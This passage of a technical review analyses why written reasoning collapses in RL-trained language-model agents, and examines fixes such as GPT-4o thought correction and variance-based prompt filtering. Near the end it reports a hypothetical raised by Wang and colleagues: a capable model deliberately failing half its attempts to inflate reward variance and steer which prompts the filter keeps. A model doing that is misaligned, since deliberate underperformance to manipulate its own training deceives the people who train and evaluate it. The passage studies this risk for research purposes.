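On Bandit, a seven-billion-parameter model chose Dragon, the better option, because it associated the name with power and stable rewards. It expected Phoenix to be more variable, but Phoenix gives a fixed reward and Dragon's reward varies. The model still earned a reward of 1, despite its false reason. On FrozenLake, another agent of the same size gave a poor command but earned a high reward because the ice changed its path.

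Wrong reasoning did not always earn a reward. A half-billion-parameter agent wrote that it was clearing a wall, which Sokoban doesn't allow, and earned only penalties for its moves. These are selected examples, so they show that reward can fail to match the quality of the reasoning, but not how often this happens. To measure how much the reward favors correct reasoning, researchers would need to compare success rates after correct and incorrect reasoning on the same grids.

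### Agents trained without written reasoning

Reasoning may also fade because the task does not require it. *RAGEN* (Wang et al.) suggests that simple action spaces let shallow strategies succeed. It compared half-billion-parameter agents with and without written reasoning on both Bandit and Sokoban. The Bandit tests used a new pair of professions, and the reversed version swaps the rewards so that the safe-sounding profession is the risky choice.

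| Training task | Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | New names | 100% | 81.25% |
| Bandit | Reversed rewards | 67.58% | 56.25% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban | 21.48% | 20.73% |
| Sokoban | New symbols | 18.75% | 26.17% |
| Sokoban | Larger puzzles | 2.34% | 2.73% |
| Sokoban | FrozenLake | 19.92% | 19.53% |

Reasoning helped on Bandit but made little difference on the other tests, except Sokoban with new symbols. There, the agent without reasoning solved 67 of 256 puzzles and the agent with reasoning solved 48. That gap is about two standard errors, counting only the randomness of the test. The paper gives one score per condition, so differences between training runs could add to the uncertainty.

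A separate experiment is better evidence that Sokoban does not require written reasoning. Wang and colleagues used a search algorithm to generate 1,000 training examples with correct moves, then fine-tuned a model to output only the moves. It solved 74.6% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 20.3% for a model trained with reinforcement learning. On FrozenLake the two models' scores were close, at 23% and 21.8%.

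Losing written reasoning counts as efficiency rather than degradation if the agent performs at least as well without it, including on altered versions of the task. The Sokoban comparison meets this condition, but only at a success rate of about 21%. The fine-tuned model had correct moves to copy, whereas an agent that learns from its own attempts has to find them. Written reasoning might have helped that agent improve further if the reward had favored accurate plans.

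Bandit is harder to interpret because reasoning helped the agent handle new names, yet it shrank during training. The early reasoning may have helped the agent find a general rule that it later applied without writing it out. Testing saved versions of the same agent on new names would show whether it still performed well after its reasoning shrank. The reward does not penalize the agent for each token of reasoning, so efficiency describes the shorter reasoning but does not explain what caused it.

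### Thought collapse in a card game

An experiment by a different research group suggests that reasoning can fade even in tasks that require it. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language agents, which take both images and text as input. The main task was Points24, a card game in which the agent sees four cards and must use all of them in a formula that equals 24.

The agent adds one number or symbol to the formula at a time, for up to 20 steps. It receives a reward of 10 for a correct formula, −1 for a wrong formula or an illegal move, and 0 for other moves. At each step, it writes a thought that lists the cards and proposes a formula, then writes an action.

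The baseline was RL4VLM, an earlier method that trains such agents with PPO on the environment's reward alone. It defines the log-probability of a decision as

$$\log\pi(\text{decision})=\lambda\log\pi(\text{thought})+\log\pi(\text{action}),$$

where λ is 0.5 for Points24 (and is unrelated to the λ in advantage estimation). The thought therefore shares the action's advantage at half weight. This keeps a long thought from outweighing a short action, but the reward still ignores whether the thought is right.

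During training, the agent's thoughts became repetitive and stopped matching the game. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse. At two points in training, the agent wrote "I should append '10' to the current formula" and played 10, although the game states were different. The failure appeared in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and doubling training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps did not fix it.

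A longer example shows a different pattern, in which the agent's thoughts still followed the written formula but no longer matched the cards in the image. After writing "(10-", the agent made seven illegal moves in a row. Illegal moves leave the game unchanged, so it faced the same cards and formula each time, yet it listed five different hands. Some of its proposed formulas did equal 24 for the cards it listed.

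The first pattern resembles low-entropy collapse. The second is closer to template collapse because the thoughts vary but don't reflect part of the input. Wei and colleagues did not measure mutual information, so neither example shows how much the thoughts depended on the input overall. Rising success did not hide the bad reasoning in this case, because the model solved 3.0% of games before training with RL4VLM and 2.5% after.

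Thought collapse was rare in three simpler card and number tasks that also rewarded only outcomes, so an outcome-based reward alone does not always cause it. This also counts against efficiency as a general explanation, because collapse occurred mainly in the long, difficult game rather than the short ones.

### Correcting thoughts during training

Wei and colleagues' remedy, Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR), uses a second model, GPT-4o, to correct the agent's thoughts. After each step, GPT-4o checks whether the thought names the right cards, proposes a valid formula and leads to a suitable action. GPT-4o can call a program that finds every formula equal to 24 for the cards it recognizes. If the thought is wrong, it writes a corrected one.

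The agent then trains on two losses at once. PPO uses the game's reward, while a supervised loss makes the corrected thought more likely:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{thought}}=-\sum_t\log P(\text{token}_t\mid\text{state, earlier tokens}).$$

If the agent sees a 7 but writes 8, this loss directly raises the probability of 7. A low reward would only make the whole attempt less likely. The training software samples from all earlier corrections, so the agent keeps practicing on old states as its behavior changes. GTR also rewards valid formatting, discourages repetition and ends games that the agent can no longer win.

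The table gives success rates on Points24, EZPoints (a two-card version with a target of 12) and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The ALFWorld figures for reinforcement learning are the highest reached during training.

| Agent | Points24 | EZPoints | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 7 billion parameters | 3.0% | 39.0% | 6% |
| RL4VLM, outcome reward only | 2.5% | 48.0% | 4% |
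| Thought correction without reinforcement learning | 11.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GTR | 17.5% | 94.5% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 79.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o with the formula program | 13.5% | Not reported | Not reported |

GTR did far better than RL4VLM on all three tasks. On Points24, corrections alone produced most of the improvement, and adding reinforcement learning raised success from 11.0% to 17.5%. GTR also scored four points higher than GPT-4o with the program, which supplied its corrections. If each score comes from 200 games, which would fit the rounding, that lead could easily be due to chance.

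GTR nearly doubled success on EZPoints, even though thought collapse was not evident there, so better scores do not prove that GTR worked by preventing collapse. Part of its benefit probably comes from ordinary teaching, since the corrections contain information about cards and formulas that the reward lacks.

Removing parts of the method gives more specific evidence:

- When Wei and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the thought corrections, the agent did not reach GTR's performance, and its outputs suggested that thought collapse might return.
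- When they took away the formula program, the corrections became unreliable, performance did not improve, and the agent's reasoning stayed illogical.
- When they stopped reusing old corrections, the agent improved early but then had difficulty making further progress.
- When they trained the agent to copy GPT-4o's actions as well as its thoughts, results were worse, partly because GPT-4o sometimes approved actions that did not match the thoughts.

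The first result is the best evidence that outcome rewards could not maintain the agent's reasoning, but it comes from reading the outputs rather than measuring how much they depend on the input.

GTR's success also fits the weak-signal explanation. At a 3% success rate, all sixteen attempts at a game would fail about 61% of the time, so the reward would often not distinguish a winning formula from a losing one. The corrections give the agent a strong, input-specific signal at every step, even when the rewards are similar. Wei and colleagues also list an entropy coefficient of 0.01, ten times the value in the RAGEN papers, and do not report a run without it.

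It is also unclear whether GTR stopped the reward from reinforcing thoughts. The paper's overview describes supervised updates for thoughts and PPO updates for actions, but its algorithm still uses the formula that combines the probabilities of both. If the reward kept acting on thoughts, GTR counteracted its effect without removing it.

### Scores for intermediate steps

Process rewards are scores for intermediate steps, not just for the final outcome. They can come from a model trained on human ratings, from estimates of how often a step leads to success, or from another model that judges the text.

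Wei and colleagues gave the agent numerical scores from a vision-language model. On Points24, its returns rose somewhat, but its success rate did not. Scores based on fixed rules did not raise success either. Wei and colleagues argue that a number contains too little information to guide a weak agent. A score of 2 out of 10, for example, does not show which card the agent misread. They also argue that the agent can exploit a flawed score.

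Rewards for intermediate actions may not help if the reasoning itself is not scored. ALFWorld gives the agent 50 points for completing a task, 1 for each subgoal and −1 for each illegal action. Under RL4VLM, success and returns still declined, and Wei and colleagues saw signs of thought collapse. In one example, the agent had to put a keychain in a safe but chose to look around in eight of the ten steps shown, with slightly different wording each time.

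In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues tested a form of advantage estimation that accounts for separate turns. It improved a half-billion-parameter agent's performance on Sokoban. They report only the effect on performance, and assigning credit more accurately to useful turns does not necessarily improve how credit is assigned to the reasoning within them.

In the main text of *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues write that stepwise rewards do not prevent drift toward generic templates, but in the appendix they write only that such rewards do not necessarily prevent it. They don't test the claim. Their reason is the weak-signal argument, which applies to rewards for intermediate actions. But a reward that scored the reasoning itself could differ between a good plan and a generic one that leads to the same moves.

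None of these experiments shows that a process reward made reasoning depend more on the input. A suitable test would measure the mutual information between input and reasoning, then check whether the agent's moves follow its reasoning. Both are needed because an agent could satisfy a judge by copying its input into its reasoning.

### Training on the model's own outputs

A model's reasoning could also narrow because the model trains on its own text. Wang and colleagues compare the Echo Trap with models trained on generated data. Such models can lose rare text because it seldom enters the training set. If an agent uses a phrasing in 1% of its rollouts, a sample of 16 rollouts has about an 85% chance of not containing it. Training reinforces other phrasings instead, and the rare one may become rarer.

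The comparison is incomplete, because reinforcement learning also makes low-scoring text less likely and gets new information from the environment. The self-training explanation most directly predicts less varied outputs, which fits the Echo Trap better than template collapse.

Evidence from agents is limited. Wang and colleagues varied how many updates they made before collecting new rollouts. Agents trained on fresh rollouts at every update learned faster and performed better on other tasks than agents that reused rollouts for five or ten updates. Frequently training on the latest outputs was therefore not harmful by itself. But every agent trained on its own outputs, and they report success rather than input dependence.

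GTR introduces text from another model, but the accuracy of that model's corrections also mattered. When Wei and colleagues removed GTR's formula program, GPT-4o still supplied outside text, and the agent did not improve. GTR's success alone therefore does not support the self-training explanation.

### Where the predictions differ

The explanations can operate together, but each makes a prediction that does not follow from weak reward signals.

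| Explanation | Distinct prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The reward ignores reasoning | Reasoning can become generic even on prompts with large reward differences | Partly supported by filtering individual rollouts |
| The task does not need written reasoning | Reasoning fades without hurting performance, and survives where it is needed | Sokoban fits, but Points24 does not |
| The model trains on its own outputs | Variety shrinks even without reward or regularizers | The Echo Trap fits, but template collapse keeps its variety |

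In its rollout-filtering run, *RAGEN-2* used only each prompt's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring rollouts. This selection increases the reward differences within a prompt, so the weak-signal explanation predicts that reasoning will depend more on the input, but the mutual-information estimate fell. Wang and colleagues argue that selecting extremes amplifies noise when a prompt's rewards vary little. The outcome explanation also fits, because the selection strengthens the updates to whatever text accompanied the moves in those rollouts.

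This experiment has one run per setting, and its description is inconsistent. According to the text, Wang and colleagues kept the top eight and bottom eight rollouts per prompt, which would be all 16, but the table lists 64 of 128.

Other runs in the same paper are evidence against outcome rewards as a complete explanation. Their reward also ignored the content of the reasoning, but filtering or regularization kept their mutual information stable. All of these runs trained on the model's own outputs, so self-training alone cannot explain the difference either.

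A more direct test would be to set λ to zero in RL4VLM's formula. This would stop the reward from acting directly on thoughts but leave the game, the reward and the entropy bonus unchanged. If thoughts then stayed tied to the cards, the reward's direct effect on them would be the likely cause of collapse. If they still became generic, the entropy bonus or changes in parameters shared with the actions would be more likely causes.

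## Filtering prompts by reward variance

If prompts whose rollouts earn nearly equal rewards cause template collapse, trainers may be able to prevent it by leaving those prompts out of the update. Wang and colleagues call their version SNR-Aware Filtering, after the signal-to-noise ratio. It needs no extra rollouts, because training already collects and scores several per prompt.

### The algorithm

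At each iteration, the training software:

1. computes each prompt's reward variance from its rollouts;
2. ranks the prompts from highest variance to lowest;
3. keeps the fewest top-ranked prompts that together hold at least a fraction ρ of the total variance;
4. updates the model on the rollouts from those prompts only.

If V₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th highest variance among P prompts, the number of prompts kept is

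$$k^*=\min\Big\{k:\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}V_{(j)}\ \ge\ \rho\sum_{i=1}^{P}V_i\Big\}.$$

Suppose eight prompts have variances of 5.5, 4.5, 1.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The total is 12, so with ρ = 0.9 the variances of the kept prompts must add up to at least 10.8. The top two add up to 10.0 and the top three to 11.5, so the filter keeps three prompts, and the update uses 48 of the 128 rollouts. In one of the Sokoban runs, the filter kept an average of 3.2 prompts at this setting.

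The dropped prompts contribute no gradient, not even from the regularizers. In the earlier example with one informative prompt in eight, the regularizers supplied 44% of the update. Updating on the informative prompt alone would cut their share to 9%.

The threshold is relative, so the filter cannot detect when a whole batch is uninformative. If all eight Sokoban prompts have a variance of 0.17, which can come entirely from the penalty per action, the filter keeps all eight. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, the full set of prompts always reaches the threshold, so the filter cannot reject an entire batch, although they write that it can. Rejecting a batch requires an additional rule, such as the software's option to remove prompts with zero variance before ranking.

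### Earlier filters

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues ranked prompts by the standard deviation of their rewards and kept a fixed percentage. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping 75% delayed the collapse in performance from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. GRPO benefited less. StarPO-S keeps 25% by default, but they warned that such aggressive filtering might not suit every task. StarPO-S also removes the KL penalty and loosens PPO's upper clipping limit, so its overall improvement is not due to filtering alone.

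*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, filters prompts in single-turn mathematics. It discards every problem that the model answers correctly in all 16 attempts or in none, then samples more problems until the batch is full. Adding this step to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model raised its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain from any of the five changes added one after another.

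DAPO's objective contains neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, so this gain cannot come from switching off regularizers on uninformative prompts. *DAPO* attributes it to keeping the number of informative prompts per batch constant. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that the same step hindered further improvement once accuracy had peaked, around step 75, and substantially increased the compute needed for sampling.

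The three filters treat the eight prompts in the example differently:

| Filter | Rule | Prompts kept |
|---|---|---|
| StarPO-S default | The quarter with the highest reward spread | 2 |
| DAPO | All with nonzero variance, then new prompts to refill the batch | 7, plus a replacement |
| SNR-Aware Filtering, ρ = 0.9 | The fewest that hold 90% of the variance | 3 |

Unlike the StarPO-S rule, SNR-Aware Filtering adapts to the batch, keeping a smaller share of prompts as training goes on and more of them reach zero variance. It does not refill the batch, as DAPO does. Wang and colleagues describe DAPO's filter as the special case in which ρ approaches 1, because at ρ = 1 the formula drops only the prompts with zero variance.

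### Results across algorithms, sizes and input types

The table shows how many percentage points filtering added to the peak success rate or took away from it.

| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | +16.0 | +10.9 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DAPO | +5.1 | +2.1 | +2.8 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | +9.0 | −3.0 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
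| Qwen2.5-3B, Dr. GRPO | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PPO | +22.9 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PPO | +6.2 | +1.6 | +7.0 | +1.6 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | +4.9 | −0.6 | +11.7 | +0.3 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +14.2 | +2.3 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +4.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | +18.8 | −0.2 | +3.7 | −1.2 | +5.3 |

The average for GRPO appears to be a mistake, because its four changes average about 2.4 points, not 3.7.

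Filtering raised the peak in 26 of the 36 cells and lowered it in eight. About two-thirds of the total gain comes from Sokoban. On Countdown, the average gain is half a point, partly because most of the models already solved more than 95% of the problems. Each success rate comes from 512 test prompts, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

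Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that accepts images, gained the most from filtering. On FrozenLake, its success rate rose from 19.5% to 79.0% with image input and from 16.0% to 69.5% with text input. On Sokoban, it rose by 12 points with image input and 6 points with text input.

PPO may benefit more than GRPO because the filter also removes the random updates that PPO's critic can cause on prompts whose responses all receive the same reward. DAPO's gain may be smaller because its baseline appears to include DAPO's own filter, which would leave fewer uninformative prompts to remove.

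### Time per step and the number of prompts

Computing the variances takes less than 0.1% of an iteration's time, and updating on fewer rollouts saves much more time than that. Wang and colleagues measured the savings on Sokoban with Qwen2.5-3B, always collecting 128 rollouts but dividing them among different numbers of prompts.

| Prompts × rollouts per prompt | Success without filter | Success with filter | Change in time per step |
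|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 1 | 23.6% | Not possible | Not applicable |
| 64 × 2 | 18.8% | 27.3% | −29% |
| 32 × 4 | 24.2% | 27.4% | −41% |
| 8 × 16 | 15.6% | 23.6% | −26% |

Filtering shortens only the update, because the model still has to generate all 128 rollouts. With the default eight prompts, time per step fell from 89.2 to 65.9 seconds.

The table also shows that using more prompts, which is simpler than filtering, can improve on the unfiltered default. Without a filter, success reached 24.2% with 32 prompts and 23.6% with 128 prompts and one rollout each. The latter matches the result with eight filtered prompts. The filter may therefore have helped in the main experiments partly by compensating for a small set of prompts. Filtering still added 3.2 percentage points with 32 prompts and 8.6 with 64, but each comparison uses only one result per setting.

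### Filtering prompts or filtering rollouts

A filter that drops prompts also changes which puzzles the model trains on. Wang and colleagues tested whether this explains the gains by comparing prompt filtering with the rollout filter described earlier, which keeps every prompt. Success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8% with rollout filtering and to 23.6% with prompt filtering.

The paper concludes that the benefit does not come from a biased selection of prompts, but the comparison supports a weaker conclusion. Rollout filtering gained only 3.9 points, compared with 10.7 for prompt filtering, so the choice of puzzles could account for most of the difference. Even the 3.9-point gain could be due to chance, because it is less than two standard errors and about as large as the differences between unfiltered runs in the paper's tables.

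The advantage of prompt filtering fits Wang and colleagues' argument that selecting extremes amplifies noise, because filtering leaves out prompts whose responses earn nearly the same reward.

### When variance is a poor guide

Reward variance can reflect luck rather than useful information. Suppose an agent uses a good plan in half of its rollouts and a bad plan in the other half. On one map, the good plan succeeds 20% of the time and the bad plan never does. On another, both plans succeed half the time by luck. The reward variance is 0.09 on the first map and 0.25 on the second, so the filter ranks the second map higher, although its rewards contain no information about which plan is better.

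In Wang and colleagues' experiment with random moves on FrozenLake, filtering had a clear advantage up to 50% randomness but lost it at 80% to 100%. They say the weak-signal explanation predicts this limit, but almost any explanation would predict the result at 100%, where no plan can help.

Filtering can also fail when all prompts have similar variances, since it then has no clear basis for choosing among them. To predict this, Wang and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean. The ratio is zero if all variances are equal and about 1.4 for the eight prompts in the example. They report it for three settings:

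| Setting | Ratio | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 14-billion-parameter model | 1.29 | +4.6 points |
| Sokoban, 3-billion-parameter model | 1.16 | +3.2 points |
| FrozenLake with GRPO, 3-billion-parameter model | 0.33 | −5.0 points |

Three settings are too few to validate the ratio, especially since the one with a low ratio also uses a different environment. The FrozenLake loss is also surprisingly large. The lowest reported variance there is 0.22 and the mean is 0.54. If these values describe a typical batch of 32 prompts, the filter could drop at most seven. Dropping so few prompts seems unlikely to lower performance by five points, so the loss may be partly due to chance.

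The reported values may be standard deviations rather than variances. FrozenLake gives a reward of 0 or 1, and with eight rollouts the variance of such a reward cannot exceed 0.29, well below the reported mean of 0.54. Format penalties could raise this limit, but probably not enough. On Sokoban, the highest reported values are 6.00 with eight rollouts per prompt and 6.52 with four. If half of a prompt's rollouts succeeded, the standard deviations would be about 6.1 and 6.6, close to the reported values, while the variances would be about 37 and 43. Standard deviations would also explain the low values in the quartile experiment, which otherwise look like averages over many iterations.

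Anyone reproducing the filter needs to know whether it uses standard deviations or variances. Both rank prompts in the same order, but the same ρ can keep a different number of prompts. If the eight values in the example were standard deviations, the variances would total about 52.8, and the top two prompts would account for more than 90% of that.

### Hard prompts and inflated variance

The filter may discard prompts that the model almost never solves, even though a rare success on one of them is valuable. If the success probability is 2%, all 16 rollouts fail about 72% of the time, and the reward variance is then zero. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes DAPO's filter on these grounds, arguing that it biases training toward medium-difficulty problems.

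SNR-Aware Filtering can discard a hard prompt even when one of its rollouts succeeds. Suppose a batch has eight prompts with 16 rollouts each. Four prompts are solved in half their rollouts, one hard prompt is solved once, and the other three are never solved. With a pass/fail reward, the variance is 0.267 for each half-solved prompt and 0.0625 for the hard one. The four half-solved prompts account for 94% of the total variance, so at ρ = 0.9 the filter drops the hard prompt, which DAPO's filter would keep.

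Researchers have proposed two ways to learn more from hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* gives these prompts more rollouts, which raises the chance of seeing a success. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead increases the advantage of rare correct answers within DAPO. It reports results on mathematical problems from the best checkpoint for each algorithm, so these results do not show whether the method would keep an agent's reasoning dependent on its input.

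Wang and colleagues also warn that a capable model could inflate its reward variance to influence the filter. For example, a model could keep a puzzle in the training set by deliberately failing half of its attempts at it. They report no case of this. The reward discourages deliberate failure, so the model would need some other reason to do it. They also caution that aggressive filtering may narrow exploration and that trainers need to tune ρ for each task.

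### How reliable the gains are

Wang and colleagues report no random seeds or confidence intervals for these results. Each success rate is also the highest from any evaluation during a run, which makes the reported rates too high on average. An agent with a constant success rate of 15% could score about 18% in the best of 40 evaluations. Longer runs also have an advantage because they include more evaluations, and the paper's stopping rules end collapsed runs early.

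The inconsistency between the paper's tables also makes the size of the gain uncertain. Peak success on Sokoban ranges from 12.9% to 17% without filtering and from 23.6% to 38% with it, so the gain could be from about 7 to 25 points. Still, all three filtered results are higher than all three unfiltered ones. If filtering made no difference and the six results were independent, that would happen one time in 20, so filtering probably does help on Sokoban.

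The claim that this filter is best has less support. According to the main text, it consistently beats keeping a fixed share of prompts. In the appendix, however, the filter scored 38% on Sokoban with ρ = 0.9, compared with 44% for keeping the top half of prompts and 45% for keeping every prompt with at least a fifth of the highest variance.

### Whether success confirms the explanation

Filtering removes the regularizers' effect on low-variance prompts, as the weak-signal explanation requires. It also removes PPO's random updates on those prompts, shifts training toward puzzles of medium difficulty, and reduces the number of rollouts per update. Any of these changes could raise success.

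A control that dropped the same number of prompts at random would help separate these effects, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. The closest comparison is the earlier run on the lowest-variance half of the prompts. It trailed the run on the highest-variance half by 15 points, which suggests that high variance is useful. But it beat training on all prompts by 12 points, so updating on fewer rollouts may help by itself.

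Comparisons with other selection rules support the use of variance more directly. Selecting prompts by reward variance gave 38%, compared with 24% for total reward, 23% for the variance of entropy, 20% for entropy and 16% for response length. Only the reward-variance run never fell below 1%. This is evidence that reward variance identifies useful prompts, but a prompt can be useful because it is neither too easy nor too hard, regardless of the regularizers' effect.

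Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem under the heading that filtering reduces the error of the gradient estimate. If the filter keeps a set S of n prompts and σᵢ² is the noise in prompt i's gradient, the error is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sigma_i^2.$$

The formula is correct, but it doesn't imply that filtering reduces the error. If all eight prompts are equally noisy, the error is σ²/8 without filtering and σ²/3 when the filter keeps three, because an average over fewer prompts is less precise. The error falls only if the dropped prompts have more than about 3.7 times as much noise as the kept ones. The paper assumes that prompts with low reward variance are the noisy ones, but in a plain policy gradient their advantages are small, so their noise tends to be small too.

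In the extreme case, all responses to a dropped prompt receive the same reward, so under GRPO without regularizers the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient. Dropping five such prompts from a batch of eight makes the average gradient 8/3 times as long without changing its direction. The Adam optimizer largely cancels this change in scale, so the filter would have little effect unless the software also refilled the batch, as DAPO does.

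A sharper experiment would keep the reward-driven update on every prompt but turn off the regularizers on low-variance prompts. If the weak-signal explanation is right, this should protect input-dependent reasoning about as well as the full filter. If it has no effect, the filter must work in another way. Researchers would have to measure both mutual information and success on more than one task.

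### Training for input dependence directly

Filtering affects input dependence only indirectly, through the choice of prompts. A trainer could instead add mutual information to the training objective. *MIRTH* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for robot-control agents, but its model learns by imitating recorded robot movements rather than by reinforcement learning, and its small set of reasoning tokens contains lists of numbers rather than words.

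For each example in a batch of B, the software compares the reasoning with the actions from every example. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s(r_i,a_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s(r_i,a_j)/\tau}},$$

where r stands for the reasoning, a for the actions, s for a measure of similarity and τ for a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between matches. The loss is low when the reasoning resembles its own actions more than anyone else's. With eight examples, it is about 2.08 if the reasoning fits all the actions equally well, and it approaches zero if each match is clear. Another loss of the same form matches the reasoning to the camera images and instructions.

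This objective trains the model on the same multiple-choice test used to estimate mutual information. Sun and colleagues report near-perfect success on LIBERO, a simulated robotics benchmark, and worse performance when they remove either the reasoning objective or the memory component. These results suggest that the objective can help an agent, but they do not show whether it prevents template collapse, because the model produces no written reasoning that could become generic.

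Rewarding mutual information between the input and the written reasoning would also encourage an agent to copy its input. If every grid in the batch required different moves, a copied grid would even satisfy the loss that matches reasoning to actions. A trainer using such a reward would therefore need a swap test to check whether the agent's moves followed its plan.
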